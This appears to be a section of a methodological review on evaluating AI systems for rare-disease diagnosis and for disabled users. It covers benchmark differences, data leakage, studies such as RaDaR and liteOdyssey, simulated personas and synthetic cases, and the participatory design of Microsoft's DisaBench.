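The choice of benchmark explained more of the variation than the type of system or the form of the input. Pooled recall@1 was 52.0% on RareBench, a family of test sets from several sources, and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, the collection that Reese and colleagues used. About 53% of the Phenopacket Store's diseases are ultra-rare (affecting fewer than one person in a million), compared with 29% of RareBench's. These shares are approximate because prevalence data could be matched to only half of the Phenopacket Store's diseases.

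Part of the gap between the RareBench and Phenopacket results comes from differences in the systems tested. Two of the six RareBench results are for language models with added tools or retrieval, while both Phenopacket results are for a model working alone. Excluding those two RareBench results lowers the benchmark's simple average from about 52% to 44%, which is still twice the Phenopacket figure.

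Rarity is not the whole explanation either, as the results for language models working alone on four test sets show:

| Test set | Cases | Diseases | Share of diseases that are ultra-rare | Recall@1, models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Rare Disease List | 152 | 66 | 2% | 65% |
| MAC Medline | 302 | 301 | 30% | 16–20% |
| LIRICAL (part of RareBench) | 370 | 252 | about 45% | 26–38% |
| Phenopacket Store | 4,917–5,980 | 360–694 | 53% | 15–24% |

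MAC Medline has about the same share of ultra-rare diseases as RareBench, but models working alone scored 16% to 20% on it and mostly 32% to 46% on RareBench. Almost every case in MAC Medline involves a different disease. The cases also come from reports published after 2022, so the models tested are less likely to have seen them in training.

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) grouped the patients of a single benchmark by how common their diseases are, to separate the effect of rarity from other differences between benchmarks. They drew 2,000 patients from the Phenopacket Store, which by then held 10,374. Their "ultra-rare" group is broader than that of the meta-analysis and includes diseases that affect up to 9 people in a million. Eight open models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers had a recall@1 of about 40% for the less rare diseases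 and at most 4.6% for the ultra-rare ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger 2026 model, reached 18.6% on the ultra-rare diseases, or 22.4% when it reasoned before answering.

These figures average over patients. When Jiang and colleagues averaged over diseases instead, systems still scored higher on the less rare diseases, but only by a factor of two to six. A few diseases with many recorded patients probably account for much of the original gap, so benchmarks should report both averages.

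### Whether to trust the top suggestion

A doctor also needs to know which of a system's suggestions to act on. Suppose the system ranks the correct disease first for a share $p$ of patients, and the doctor accepts its top suggestion only for the share $c$ in which it seems surest. Jiang and colleagues point out that the accuracy of the accepted suggestions cannot exceed

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{c}\right).$$

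With a recall@1 of 4.6%, the system's top suggestion is correct for 46 of every 1,000 patients with ultra-rare diseases. If a doctor accepts its suggestions for 100 of those patients, at most 46 will be correct, even if its confidence scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is correct for at least 10% of these patients, so all 100 accepted suggestions could be correct.

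Real confidence scores fall well short of the ceiling. Exomiser ranked the right answer first for 13.3% of the ultra-rare patients. For the 10% of patients with the widest gap between its top two scores, it was right 29.0% of the time. The small language models' stated confidence was far too high for ultra-rare diseases. Recall@k doesn't measure whether confidence is reliable, so an evaluator should also report how often a system's most confident answers are right.

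### Cases that the model may have seen

Data leakage occurs when a model's training data includes the test cases or text about them. Tests on rare diseases are especially prone to it because published case reports supply both the test cases and much of what a model can learn about the disease. A model that recalls a report about one patient may diagnose the next patient no better than a novice would.

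Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results in their meta-analysis as having a high risk of bias. The most common reason was possible leakage, which they cited for every result except the one on MAC Medline, the test set with the newer case reports. Low scores on MAC Medline fit the suspicion that leakage inflates other results, but they may also be low because the set has only one case per disease.

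A related problem is that a model trained further on particular diseases may do much worse on others. A small model called MINT had a recall@1 of 47.6% on diseases in its training set and 7.0% on diseases outside it. Even a baseline that looked up information did better on the unseen diseases, at 13.8%. The unseen diseases may have been harder, which could explain some of the gap, but a benchmark containing only diseases from the training set would not have revealed the weakness. Another model, RareSeek, scored 68.4% on records from the institution that supplied its training data and 39.2% on RareBench.

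The best check is to withhold whole diseases from training, as the meta-analysis recommends, because a model can still learn about a disease if only some patients with it are withheld. Developers can do this for training they control. To test a commercial model whose original training they do not control, evaluators can use reports published after that training ended or hospital records that were never public. However, a rare diagnosis in a private record can identify the patient.

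Leakage can also occur within a record. A hospital note may name the disease, or mention a test that doctors order only when they suspect it. Evaluators usually cut the record just before the diagnosis appears, but the test order may remain.

### Results for 2026 models

Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 1,243 published cases covering 722 diseases. On its own, the model ranked the correct disease first in 26.5% of cases. Their system liteOdyssey, which gives the model a written diagnostic procedure and access to medical databases, did so in 59.3%.

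The procedure began as a description of how experts work. GPT-5.4 followed it on 50 development cases, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, looked for the step where each failed attempt went wrong and proposed a change. Clinicians accepted a change only if it was medically sound and did not worsen the results. They froze the text after 42 rounds. The final version instructs the model to list candidate genes, examine the evidence for and against each disease, search again if anything remains unexplained, and compare its leading diagnosis with rarer alternatives.

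To find out what caused the improvement, the researchers added the parts one at a time. The table shows recall@1 on three sets of cases. One set covers diseases that could not be matched to the Orphanet database, many of them recently described or poorly indexed.

| What GPT-5.4 had | LIRICAL (370 cases) | Not matched to Orphanet (150) | Other Phenopacket cases (573) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms only | 34.3% | 6.0% | 10.1% |
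| Better instructions | 36.8% | 4.7% | 10.1% |
| Medical sources as well | 44.9% | 30.7% | 48.7% |
| The written procedure as well | 55.9% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

Better instructions hardly helped. On the largest set, access to medical sources accounted for most of the gain, and on the unmatched diseases the sources and the procedure each added more than 25 points. The procedure also worked with other models. Qwen3.6-35B, a much smaller open model, scored 57.2% on the Phenopacket cases, compared with 59.6% for GPT-5.4, but only 40.3% on LIRICAL, where GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%.

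The table uses a strict marking rule that counts an answer only if its database identifier matches exactly. A more lenient rule, in which another AI model judges whether two names mean the same disease, raises the score of GPT-5.4 alone on the unmatched diseases from 6.0% to 10.7% but leaves the full system at 60.7%. The strict rule gives an advantage to systems that look up identifiers, so part of the apparent improvement under that rule comes from better labelling.

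The gain was nearly the same on the 679 diseases that never appeared in the development cases, which is good evidence that the procedure isn't tailored to particular diseases. Another form of leakage is still possible, because the Phenopacket cases come from published reports and the system can search PubMed, the main index of medical papers. In principle, it could find the report that describes the patient, which it could not do for a new patient.

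GPT-5.4 scored 22.9% on the Phenopacket cases, close to o1-preview's 23.6% in the test by Reese and colleagues, but the tests differ too much for these scores to show whether models have improved. The newer test selected cases differently, deliberately including poorly indexed diseases, and used a different marking method. Measuring the change would require testing both models on the same cases with the same marking.

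### Tests on hospital patients

Published cases contain less irrelevant detail than hospital records. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test from the notes of an American hospital. They used a language model to find mentions of rare diseases in the notes of 1,000 sampled patients, and four medical students checked each mention. This left 145 patients with 120 rare diseases among them. The notes yielded about 128 symptoms and findings per patient, eight times as many as in the data of Reese and colleagues, and most were unrelated to the rare disease.

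The best of five open models, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the correct disease first for 19.3% of the 145 patients (95% Wilson interval 14% to 26%) and in its top ten for 35.2%. The models tended to succeed when a patient's symptoms matched the textbook description and fail otherwise. The test may be easier than real diagnosis, because the symptoms came from discharge summaries written by doctors who already knew about the disease. It included no leading commercial model.

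The US Undiagnosed Diseases Network takes patients whose doctors have not found a diagnosis by the usual means. The liteOdyssey study tested GPT-5.3 on 515 of these patients, all of whom the network had eventually diagnosed, with 447 different diagnoses among them. The model alone ranked the correct diagnosis first for 16.7% of patients. With a version of the written procedure adapted to such patients, that rose to 20.4%, an improvement of 3.7 points (95% interval 0.6 to 6.8). The correct diagnosis was among the model's top five for 31.8% of patients with the procedure, up from 25.6% without it.

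Two physicians who did not know which version had produced each answer checked the answers for a sample of 120 patients and also found a modest improvement. The gain was therefore probably real, but it was about a ninth of the 33-point gain on published cases. These patients were much harder to diagnose than the published cases, so we cannot conclude from the lower scores alone that leakage inflated the scores on published cases.

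A score of 20% is hard to judge without knowing how well doctors do. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tools could shorten diagnostic odyssey for patients with rare diseases* (2025) describes an earlier study that compared language models with the historical clinical review of the same patients from the network. Unlike recall alone, such a comparison shows whether a model finds diagnoses that doctors missed.

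*RaDaR*, an open model trained partly on generated cases, has had the widest range of tests. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* reports its results on the records of 334 patients from four hospitals in China and Singapore. RaDaR's recall@5 ranged from 48.1% to 84.1% across the hospitals and was 66.9% at the largest.

The paper's error of 0.35 points on the 66.9% measures how much the average varies when the model answers the same questions again, not the uncertainty from testing few patients. With the hospital's 211 patients, the 95% Wilson interval is about 60% to 73%. The 84.1% comes from 27 patients with 10 diseases, and its interval is about 66% to 93%.

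When the researchers reduced the notes from the largest hospital to a list of standard symptom terms, RaDaR's recall@5 fell from 66.9% to 35.1%. These lists evidently leave out much of what helps a language model, so tests that use only symptom terms may understate what it can do with a full record. But the full notes also contain traces of the doctors' thinking, which would not be there at a patient's first visit.

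A system's score also depends on the stage of diagnosis at which it is tested. On a large set of published cases, RaDaR's recall@5 was 42.5% when the researchers removed all diagnostic test results and 70.3% when they kept everything up to the final diagnosis. A benchmark that includes late evidence measures whether a system can confirm a disease that doctors are close to finding.

### Would the diagnosis have come sooner?

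The RaDaR team tried to measure how much time RaDaR might save a patient. They reconstructed the histories of 113 patients visit by visit, and at each visit RaDaR suggested up to ten diseases using only the information available by then. Reviewers then compared the visit when the correct disease first appeared on RaDaR's list with the visit when doctors first recorded suspecting it.

RaDaR's list included the disease earlier than the doctors' notes for 61% of patients, at the same visit for 26%, and not at all for 13%. The average lead was 1.6 visits, or 1.87 months (95% interval 0.55 to 3.21). According to the paper's summary, RaDaR could save 50% of the time that patients spent at the hospital before doctors suspected the disease. This figure is the average of each patient's percentage, so a patient who waited two weeks counts as much as one who waited two years. Dividing the average lead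 by the average wait of 5.8 months gives 32%. Patients had already been ill for more than three years, on average, before they reached these hospitals, so the lead is about 4% of their total wait.

The comparison also favors the model. Over an average of about four and a half visits, RaDaR could suggest up to 45 diseases per patient, and one correct suggestion counted as a success. Doctors write down only the suspicions they think worth recording. The study did not count RaDaR's wrong suggestions or the tests that doctors might have ordered because of them. The 1.87 months is therefore closer to an upper limit on the time saved than to a forecast.

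### A randomised trial with doctors

The strongest evidence about RaDaR comes from a trial of doctors using it. Each of 84 physicians from 28 hospitals diagnosed five cases from a set of 50, first unaided. They then tried again, randomly assigned to use either an internet search or an internet search and RaDaR. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in marked the answers.

Among the 76 physicians who finished, the search group initially got 11.5% of diagnoses correct and the RaDaR group 13.3%. With help, the search group reached 28.0% and the RaDaR group 49.4%, a difference of 21.4 points (95% interval 11.2 to 31.7). The two groups took about the same time per case. If each group began with 42 physicians, as the researchers planned, six left the RaDaR group and two left the search group. Even if all six had got every case wrong, the RaDaR group would have averaged 42%.

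The physicians in the RaDaR group were also more often confident in a wrong diagnosis. They reported high or very high confidence in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% in the search group. The rate per case is more informative because the RaDaR group made fewer errors, and it was about 33 confident errors per 100 cases with RaDaR and 20 without. A confident error may stop a doctor from looking further, and a trial that reported only accuracy would have missed this difference.

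The trial used written cases from one hospital, so it does not show whether patients would get earlier diagnoses or better treatment. Because physicians in the search group were not allowed to use any language model, the trial shows that RaDaR is better than a search engine but not whether it is better than the chatbots that many doctors already have. Fifty cases can cover at most fifty rare diseases, so the trial provides little evidence about how the tool would do on the thousands of others.

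### Counting successes

OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a study of patients whose genetic tests had not explained their illness. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI published the study in *NEJM AI* in June 2026. They gave a reasoning model, o3 Deep Research, each patient's symptoms and a table of genetic variants, and asked for the most plausible genetic cause. At least two team members reviewed each suggestion. A case counted as a diagnosis only after a certified laboratory had confirmed the variant and doctors had told the family. The work led to 18 diagnoses.

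ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) described the researchers as running the data of 18 patients through the model. In fact, they ran the data of 376, which makes the success rate 4.8%. The rate differed greatly from one group of patients to another:

| Patients | Cases | Diagnoses | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 6% to 17% |
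| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% | 3% to 16% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.3% to 4% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 4% to 38% |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% | 3% to 7% |

The overall rate depends on the mix of patients, as pooled recall does. More than half of the cases were sudden deaths, and without them the rate would be 9.1%. Someone outside the team had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but they were missing from the records the team reviewed. Counting only the other 11 lowers the overall rate to 2.9%. Finding a lost diagnosis still helps the family, but it is different from solving a case that nobody had solved.

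Specialists had already examined these cases, many of them repeatedly, so a low rate does not mean the method failed. OpenAI notes that other studies that re-examined heavily reviewed cases also report gains of less than 10%. The researchers did not measure the time that reviewers spent or the number of wrong leads, so we cannot tell how much work the diagnoses took. The prompt asked for one cause per patient, so there could have been up to 358 wrong leads, about 20 for each diagnosis. If most took minutes to reject, the method is efficient, but if each needed days of a specialist's time or a new laboratory test, another method might have found more diagnoses with the same effort.

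Recall can't be calculated from the 18 diagnoses, because nobody knows how many of the remaining 358 patients have a genetic cause that the model could have found. The team also tested the method on patients with known diagnoses. It found the right gene and variant in two separate runs for 48 of 51 patients in one set, and the right diagnosis for 45 of 57 in another. But the researchers used these patients to refine the instructions, so the method would probably do worse on new patients. The study also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of the 18 diagnoses specialists would have found by re-examining the cases with newer databases and no language model.

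The same gaps appear in a 2026 news feature in the journal JMIR about ThinkRare, an algorithm that a Canadian children's hospital uses to search for patients who may have an undetected rare disease. The feature reports 21 new diagnoses and a 70% success rate so far. If the rate is the share of followed-up patients who received a diagnosis, about 30 were followed up. To judge ThinkRare, a hospital would also need to know how many patients the algorithm flagged, how staff chose which of them to follow up, and how many children with rare diseases it missed. Staff could estimate the number missed by giving a random sample of unflagged children the same assessment, but the sample would have to be large because the diseases are so rare.

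## Can generated cases or simulated users replace missing people?

Generated cases and simulated users can help developers train a system and look for faults in it, but there is little evidence that they can measure how well it serves a small group. Evaluators use three kinds of stand-in: patient descriptions written by a language model, artificial copies of datasets they cannot publish, and language models that play disabled people testing a product.

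### Generated case descriptions

RaDaR, the diagnostic model that doctors used in the randomised trial, was trained on 49,170 real case reports and 104,666 synthetic ones. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* describes how the synthetic cases were made. The process started with Orphanet's list of each disease's symptoms, which labels every symptom by how often patients have it. For each synthetic patient, a program picked up to three common symptoms as the main complaints and included each remaining symptom with a probability based on its label. To make the list less tidy, it then replaced up to three symptoms with vaguer terms, swapped in symptoms of similar diseases and sometimes dropped up to half of the list. GPT-4o turned the list into a written case without being told the disease, so that it would not just write a textbook example. It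 was then given the disease's name and corrected anything implausible.

To find out what the synthetic cases added, the team trained smaller versions of the model on different data and tested them on cases drawn from published reports. The version trained only on synthetic cases got 39.1% right, and the version trained only on real cases got 37.6%. Adding synthetic cases to real ones raised accuracy most where real reports were scarcest, by 7.3 percentage points. Accuracy kept rising as the team increased the number of synthetic cases per disease from 1 to 30, but only by a factor of about 1.3 overall.

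These are good results for training, but they do not show that synthetic cases would make a good test, because the team tested every version on real patients' cases. A training case is useful if the model learns something true about a disease from it. A test case also has to be as hard as a real one, and the test set has to include each kind of difficulty about as often as it occurs in real patients' cases.

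A score on the RaDaR cases would carry over to real patients only if Orphanet's frequency labels were accurate, which is least likely for diseases with few recorded patients. Symptoms would also have to occur independently of one another, because the program drew most of them one at a time. If a disease has a severe infant form and a mild adult form, this procedure mixes the two into patients who fit neither. GPT-4o's corrections would also have to leave in the unusual but real presentations that mislead doctors. The procedure starts from a list of symptoms, so it cannot produce cases for diseases whose symptoms nobody has recorded.

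### A simulated copy of a private dataset

The children's records in BuddyBench are private, so Eo and colleagues also released BuddyBench-Sim, an artificial version with 1,000 records. They trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each record into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. They generated records of fictional children by feeding random numbers into the trained network.

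A result on a generated copy of a dataset carries over to the original if the copy preserves the relationship that the task depends on, such as how a child's past answers predict the next one. BuddyBench-Sim preserves the correlations between pairs of variables almost perfectly, yet models score differently on it than on the original data, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

| Task | Model | Measure | Real data | Copy |
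|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a child will get a drill right | PEBG | AUC | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| The same | CIKT | AUC | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Recommend the next drill | CSRec | Recall@10 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| The same | DiffDiv | Recall@10 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Predict who will not improve | TabM | AUPRC | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Eo and colleagues therefore recommend comparing methods on the simulated copy and then testing the best few on the real data. Their results partly support this. The rank correlation between real and simulated scores was about 0.75 across 15 models for the first task and 0.68 across 19 recommenders, though a diagram in the same paper gives 0.81 and 0.74. For the first task, shortlisting the four best models on the copy would have kept PEBG, the best on the real data.

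But the same researcher would have dropped all five models, out of the 36, that use a language model to predict the child's answers, including CIKT. These had an AUC of 0.70 or 0.71 on the real data, close to the best, but only 0.54 or 0.55 on the copy. Screening on a copy is safer for comparing similar methods than for comparing different kinds, because each kind may rely on a pattern that the copy has lost.

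The copy makes the clinical prediction task look far too easy. AUPRC rose partly because a higher share of the simulated children do not improve, which raises this measure even for a model that guesses. AUC does not depend on that share, and TabM's still rose from 0.60 to 0.72. Eo and colleagues also found that AUPRC on the copy rose from 0.89 with 160 simulated children to 0.98 with 1,000, and concluded that the real task is hard mainly because there are too few children. The result does not support that conclusion, because the simulated children repeat whatever patterns the network found in fewer than 90 children in the trial. A model can learn those patterns from 1,000 simulated children, but this does not show that 1,000 real children would be as predictable.

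A copy also has the same gaps as the original. A generator can produce cases for hundreds more girls from the six or so in the trial, but it has only those few to learn from.

One advantage of simulated data over real data is that researchers know the programme's effect on every simulated child, because the generator determines it. They can therefore check whether a method recovers that effect. A method that fails this check is unlikely to work on real children.

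### Language models that play a person

Testing a product on a simulated person would work if the model answered as the real person would, including mistakes, and if simulated members of a group differed from one another as much as real ones do. Recent studies have checked both conditions against disabled people's own answers.

In *Not There Yet*, Natalie, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people with low vision multiple-choice questions about up to 25 images each. Participants answered 60% correctly on average, with individual scores from 0% to 99%. When the researchers told GPT-4o only that it had a visual impairment, it answered 92% correctly and agreed with the participant it was simulating 59% of the time. Always answering correctly would have produced about the same agreement, 60%. Adding the participant's diagnosis and description of their sight to the prompt did not raise agreement.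 Adding both the description and the participant's answers about one other image raised it to 70%, and more examples hardly helped.

Newer models have not solved the problem. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) compared Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol with human results from earlier studies. Chen gave each model a *persona*, a short description such as "You have low vision", and also compared its answers with simple rules based on the same facts. If a model given a persona does no better than such a rule, it is only repeating what was in the prompt.

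In one test, models predicted the smallest print at which each of 56 people with low vision could read sentences. Each persona included the reader's letter-chart score, contrast sensitivity and diagnosis. Using the letter-chart score itself as the prediction gave an average error of about one and a half chart lines, and no persona did better. Gemini's answers stayed within one line of that score for 50 of the 56 readers, but some people, including many with macular disease, can identify single letters and still be unable to read sentences of the same size. A simple regression on the same three facts partly predicted which readers would do worse than their letter score suggested (correlation 0.38), but the models' answers did not reliably predict this.

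In another test, the models had to arrange coloured caps as colour-blind people would. Opus reproduced the right kind of confusion in 44 of 60 trials, Gemini in 37 and Sol in 13, while a textbook rule did so in all 60. Gemini and Opus did well on green-blindness but usually gave the green-blind answer for red-blindness too. When Chen used no persona and instead changed the image colours to simulate each type of colour blindness, the models scored between 54 and 59.

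Blurring an image simulates poor sight better than describing the impairment to a model. People who saw the most blurred photographs could only guess what was in them. When Chen gave 14 models the clear photographs and a persona with equally poor sight, the models still named 84% to 98% of the objects, because the persona didn't remove any information from the image. When the models saw the blurred photographs instead, seven of them, including the three leading ones, lost as much accuracy as people did.

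When asked to estimate how often people with each level of sight would be right, the three leading models did predict between 80% and 98% of the real loss of accuracy from blur. Personas can also lead a model to reproduce human mistakes that it has learned about. Telling Gemini that it was a young adult raised its susceptibility to visual illusions from 20% to 84% of the human level. Such a model relies on what it has learned from text about people, so it is least useful for groups that researchers have rarely studied.

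### Simulated people are too alike

Chen's subtitle tests covered 88 to 94 viewers per task, including people who were deaf or hard of hearing. In one task, viewers chose between two ways of breaking a subtitle into lines. Individual viewers chose the standard break in 23% to 100% of trials. The spread was 8 to 20 times smaller among personas of the same viewers, and Opus's personas all made the same choice every time.

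The personas also reproduced none of the seven clear differences found between groups of real viewers. All 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, compared with 14 of 27 English-speaking hearing viewers. Every persona preferred two lines. The personas matched the deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers only by coincidence, because the models' usual choice happened to be the one those viewers preferred.

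*What Would GPT Click* (2026) found a similar loss of variety in ordinary usability tests, where synthetic participants' written answers differed less in meaning from one another than real people's did. A simulated group can match the average of a real one and still leave out the people for whom a product fails.

### Simulated pupils

The evidence on simulated pupils is weaker, because studies have mostly checked whether they seem plausible or consistent. A language model that can solve a problem easily has trouble playing a pupil who can't, which researchers call the *competence paradox*. *StudentSim* (2026) cites work showing that simulated students differ from real ones in how many problems they solve and which errors they make. Teachers in another study it cites found them too attentive, too fluent and emotionally flat. In *TutorUp* (2025), two participants called the simulated students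 "too smart". Such simulations are especially misleading for testing an AI tutor for pupils with learning disabilities, because a simulated pupil who understands every explanation makes every tutor look good.

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, examined simulated students with ADHD. They gave five language models descriptions of low, moderate or high levels of symptoms and ran 3,952 conversations of nine turns, about half set in a school and half in a workplace. After every third turn, the model filled in an ADHD questionnaire about itself, and a panel of three models rated the behaviour visible in the conversation. The three raters were also among the five models that played the students, so a model sometimes rated a conversation in which it had played the student.

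In open conversations about school, the students with severe symptoms kept describing themselves the same way, but their rated symptoms fell by 4 points on a 36-point scale. When the researchers asked fixed questions about lessons, group work and homework, the ratings fell by only 0.1 points. The open conversations may have moved on to topics where symptoms do not show. Whatever the cause, someone testing an AI tutor on such a student could mistake the drop for an effect of the tutor. A control conversation with no tutor would reveal the mistake.

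Models told only "You are a student" gave themselves an average score of 18.2, almost the same as those told they had moderate ADHD (18.0). The researchers stress that they did not compare any simulated student with real people who have ADHD. None of these studies compared simulated pupils with real pupils who have learning disabilities.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) points out that a simulator may be good enough for one purpose and not for another. A trainee teacher can practise staying calm with a simulated pupil whose errors are unrealistic, but an evaluator cannot use the same pupil to estimate how much real pupils would learn.

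### When the test shares the system's blind spots

Suppose that real cases of type $j$ make up a share $w_j$ of a group's cases, that a generator produces them with share $g_j$, and that the system is right about a share $R_j$ of them. Even if every generated case is realistic, the score on the generated test will be wrong by

$$\sum_j (g_j - w_j)\,R_j.$$

For example, a diagnostic system might be right about 90% of patients with typical symptoms and 20% of patients with unusual ones. If 30% of real patients have unusual symptoms, its true accuracy is 69%. If only 5% of generated patients have them, the system will score 86.5%. Generating 10,000 patients would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure, to about 86% to 87%.

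The generator and the system being tested are often both language models trained on much the same text, so the generator's omissions can match the system's weaknesses. If that text lacks writing by pupils whose first language is a sign language, the generator will not produce requests like theirs, and the test will not reveal that an AI tutor misunderstands them. The score will then be too high for the groups the generator was supposed to supply, whereas omissions unrelated to the system's weaknesses would sometimes raise the score and sometimes lower it.

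*Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how easy a generated test can be to pass. The researchers studied Persona-L, a website where designers chat with a simulated person with Down syndrome, and built a classifier to flag stereotypes in its replies. To get examples about Down syndrome, they wrote 30 sentences and had GPT-4 produce 500 more. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, was 99% on Down syndrome stereotypes and 82% overall. But the test included only about 34 sentences on Down syndrome, and GPT-4 almost certainly wrote most of them. The 99% therefore shows that the classifier recognises stereotypes as GPT-4 writes them. Interviews with ten caregivers and professionals pointed to sources of stereotypes that are partly outside single sentences, such as the tone of the replies and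 the design of the interface.

### Finding faults without estimating rates

Generated cases and simulated users can still reveal faults that could affect real people. If an AI tutor tells a simulated blind pupil to look at the red line on a graph, the developers need to fix it even if the simulation doesn't resemble any real pupil, because a real pupil could have made the same request. But the number of faults found is poor evidence of how often real pupils would meet them, and finding none is even weaker evidence.

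Simulated users would often replace other stand-ins rather than disabled participants. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review, found that many studies used their own authors, students or developers in place of disabled users. A simulated user may reveal problems that a sighted developer overlooks, and it is easy to try.

Simulating the equipment is usually better than simulating the person. *ScreenAudit* (2025) describes a tool that operates mobile apps through a real screen reader, the software that reads a screen aloud to blind people, and uses a language model to look for errors in the screen reader's announcements. Because the announcements are real, the model doesn't have to generate them. Changing the images, as Chen did, follows the same principle, but it works better for groups than for individuals. When Chen filtered the print to match each reader's eyesight,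 the average prediction was close to the truth in five of seven models, but errors for individual readers were one to two chart lines larger than the simple rule's. The filter used only letter-chart acuity and contrast sensitivity, and people with the same two measurements can read quite differently.

### Checking a simulation against a few real people

An evaluator with a small real sample can test the simulation before using it. She gives the same questions to, say, ten deaf pupils and to a simulated version of each, and checks whether the simulated answers predict the real ones better than a simple rule based on the same facts. Chen recommends this comparison, and recommends checking individual people and questions as well as averages. A standard deviation estimated from ten people can be off by nearly a factor of two, so the evaluator would notice if simulated pupils varied one-eighth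 as much as real ones, but not if they varied a third less.

She can also use prediction-powered inference, which corrects the simulated answers with the real ones. The gain depends on the correlation between the two. Across the subtitles in the line-break task, the correlation with people's choices was only 0.14 for Sol's personas and 0.05 for Gemini's. At 0.14, adding simulated answers to 50 real ones would help about as much as collecting one more real answer.

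Asking the model to predict a group's answers may work better than asking it to answer as a member. On visual illusions, the three leading models' estimates of how many people each image would mislead had correlations of 0.66 to 0.76 with the real figures. At a correlation of 0.7, 50 real answers combined with the model's predictions would be about as informative as 98 real answers alone. The correlations came from 256 adults and well-known illusions, so an evaluator would have to measure the correlation again for a small disabled group.

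Real answers can also make the simulation unnecessary. When Chen showed the models ten of a viewer's line-break choices, the models predicted the other twenty with 72% to 76% agreement. A simple predictor using the same ten choices reached 74%, and removing the persona made no difference.

An evaluator could score a diagnostic system on real and generated patient cases for every disease that has both. If the generated scores reliably predict the real ones, she could use them as a predictor in a small-area model for diseases with few or no real cases. But the diseases without real cases also have the least well-documented symptoms, so the relationship may not hold for them.

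### When there is nobody to check against

An evaluator with no real cases can report the faults she found but should not publish a rate. If she must give a number, she can vary the generator's assumptions and report the range of scores. In the diagnostic example, patients with unusual symptoms might make up 5% to 50% of all patients, which gives scores from 86.5% down to 55%. The range shows how uncertain the score is, and that the first thing to find out is the share of unusual patients. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) takes a similar approach to interface design for neurodivergent people. Its language model builds explicit assumptions about how someone uses an interface, and designers can edit them to see what changes. It is meant for examining assumptions, not for replacing participants.

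People who know the group can improve generated cases. A specialist who has treated two patients with a disease can point out what a generated case gets wrong, and caregivers can do the same for a simulated person with Down syndrome, although their view is not the person's own. The evaluator can also plan to collect real evidence as it arrives. A hospital could run the system on each undiagnosed patient, save its answer and mark it once doctors have settled the diagnosis. Six cases would still leave a wide uncertainty interval, but they would test the system on patients that neither the system nor the case generator had seen.

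## Who decides what counts as a failure?

In most evaluations, developers or hired professionals decide what counts as a failure. OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, tests chatbots on 5,000 realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote a separate marking scheme for each one, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Participatory evaluation gives part of this decision to the people affected.

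The choice can reverse a verdict. Suppose a system estimates the probability $p$ that a child has a rare muscle disease, and a doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy. If missing the disease is $R$ times as bad as a needless biopsy, the biopsy is worthwhile when $pR > 1-p$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+R}.$$

Parents who have waited years for a diagnosis might set $R$ at 20, which justifies a biopsy at any probability above 5%. A hospital that sets $R$ at 5 would require a probability above 17%. A system that recommends a biopsy at 10% meets the parents' standard but not the hospital's, and more test cases would not settle which standard to use.

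### How Microsoft built DisaBench

The fullest recent example of participatory evaluation is DisaBench, a test of language models for harm to disabled people that Kim and colleagues at Microsoft published in May 2026. Disabled people and red-teamers, who attack AI systems to find their faults, first tried out several models and noted what went wrong, rather than starting from an existing list of harms. In five one-hour online workshops, more than 100 people, covering all the major types of disability, also described failures from their own use of AI.

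In five further working sessions, the team turned these failures into categories. It kept a category only if testers could observe the harm in models' answers and the disabled contributors considered it meaningful. The contributors therefore had an effective veto, because a harm that they did not recognise was dropped however easy it was to measure. Twelve categories remained:

| Category | What the model does | Prompts |
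|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Gives instructions that are unsafe for someone with the disability | 10 |
| Lost opportunities | Discourages people from asking for accommodations or asserting rights | 16 |
| Identity | Encourages people to hide their disability | 23 |
| Dehumanisation | Treats people as objects or burdens | 16 |
| Stereotyping and mocking | Repeats stereotypes | 32 |
| Erasure | Ignores disability where it is relevant | 10 |
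| Worse service | Gives poorer answers once someone mentions a disability | 12 |
| Pity and glorification | Presents disability as tragic or heroic | 11 |
| Reinforcement, neurodiversity and learning | Amplifies neurodivergent patterns | 10 |
| Reinforcement, mental health | Deepens a harmful spiral | 12 |
| Denial of human rights | Excludes people from rights or services | 11 |
| Digital strain | Overloads readers with long or inconsistent text | 12 |

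The team then wrote 175 prompts. Of these, 81 are everyday requests, such as asking how a blind person can cook an egg, and 94 are adversarial. Workshop participants supplied the adversarial tactics, which include writing as an employer or policymaker and suggesting that a contested condition such as chronic fatigue is exaggerated. GPT-4o drafted 26 of the prompts, and a disability specialist revised each draft.

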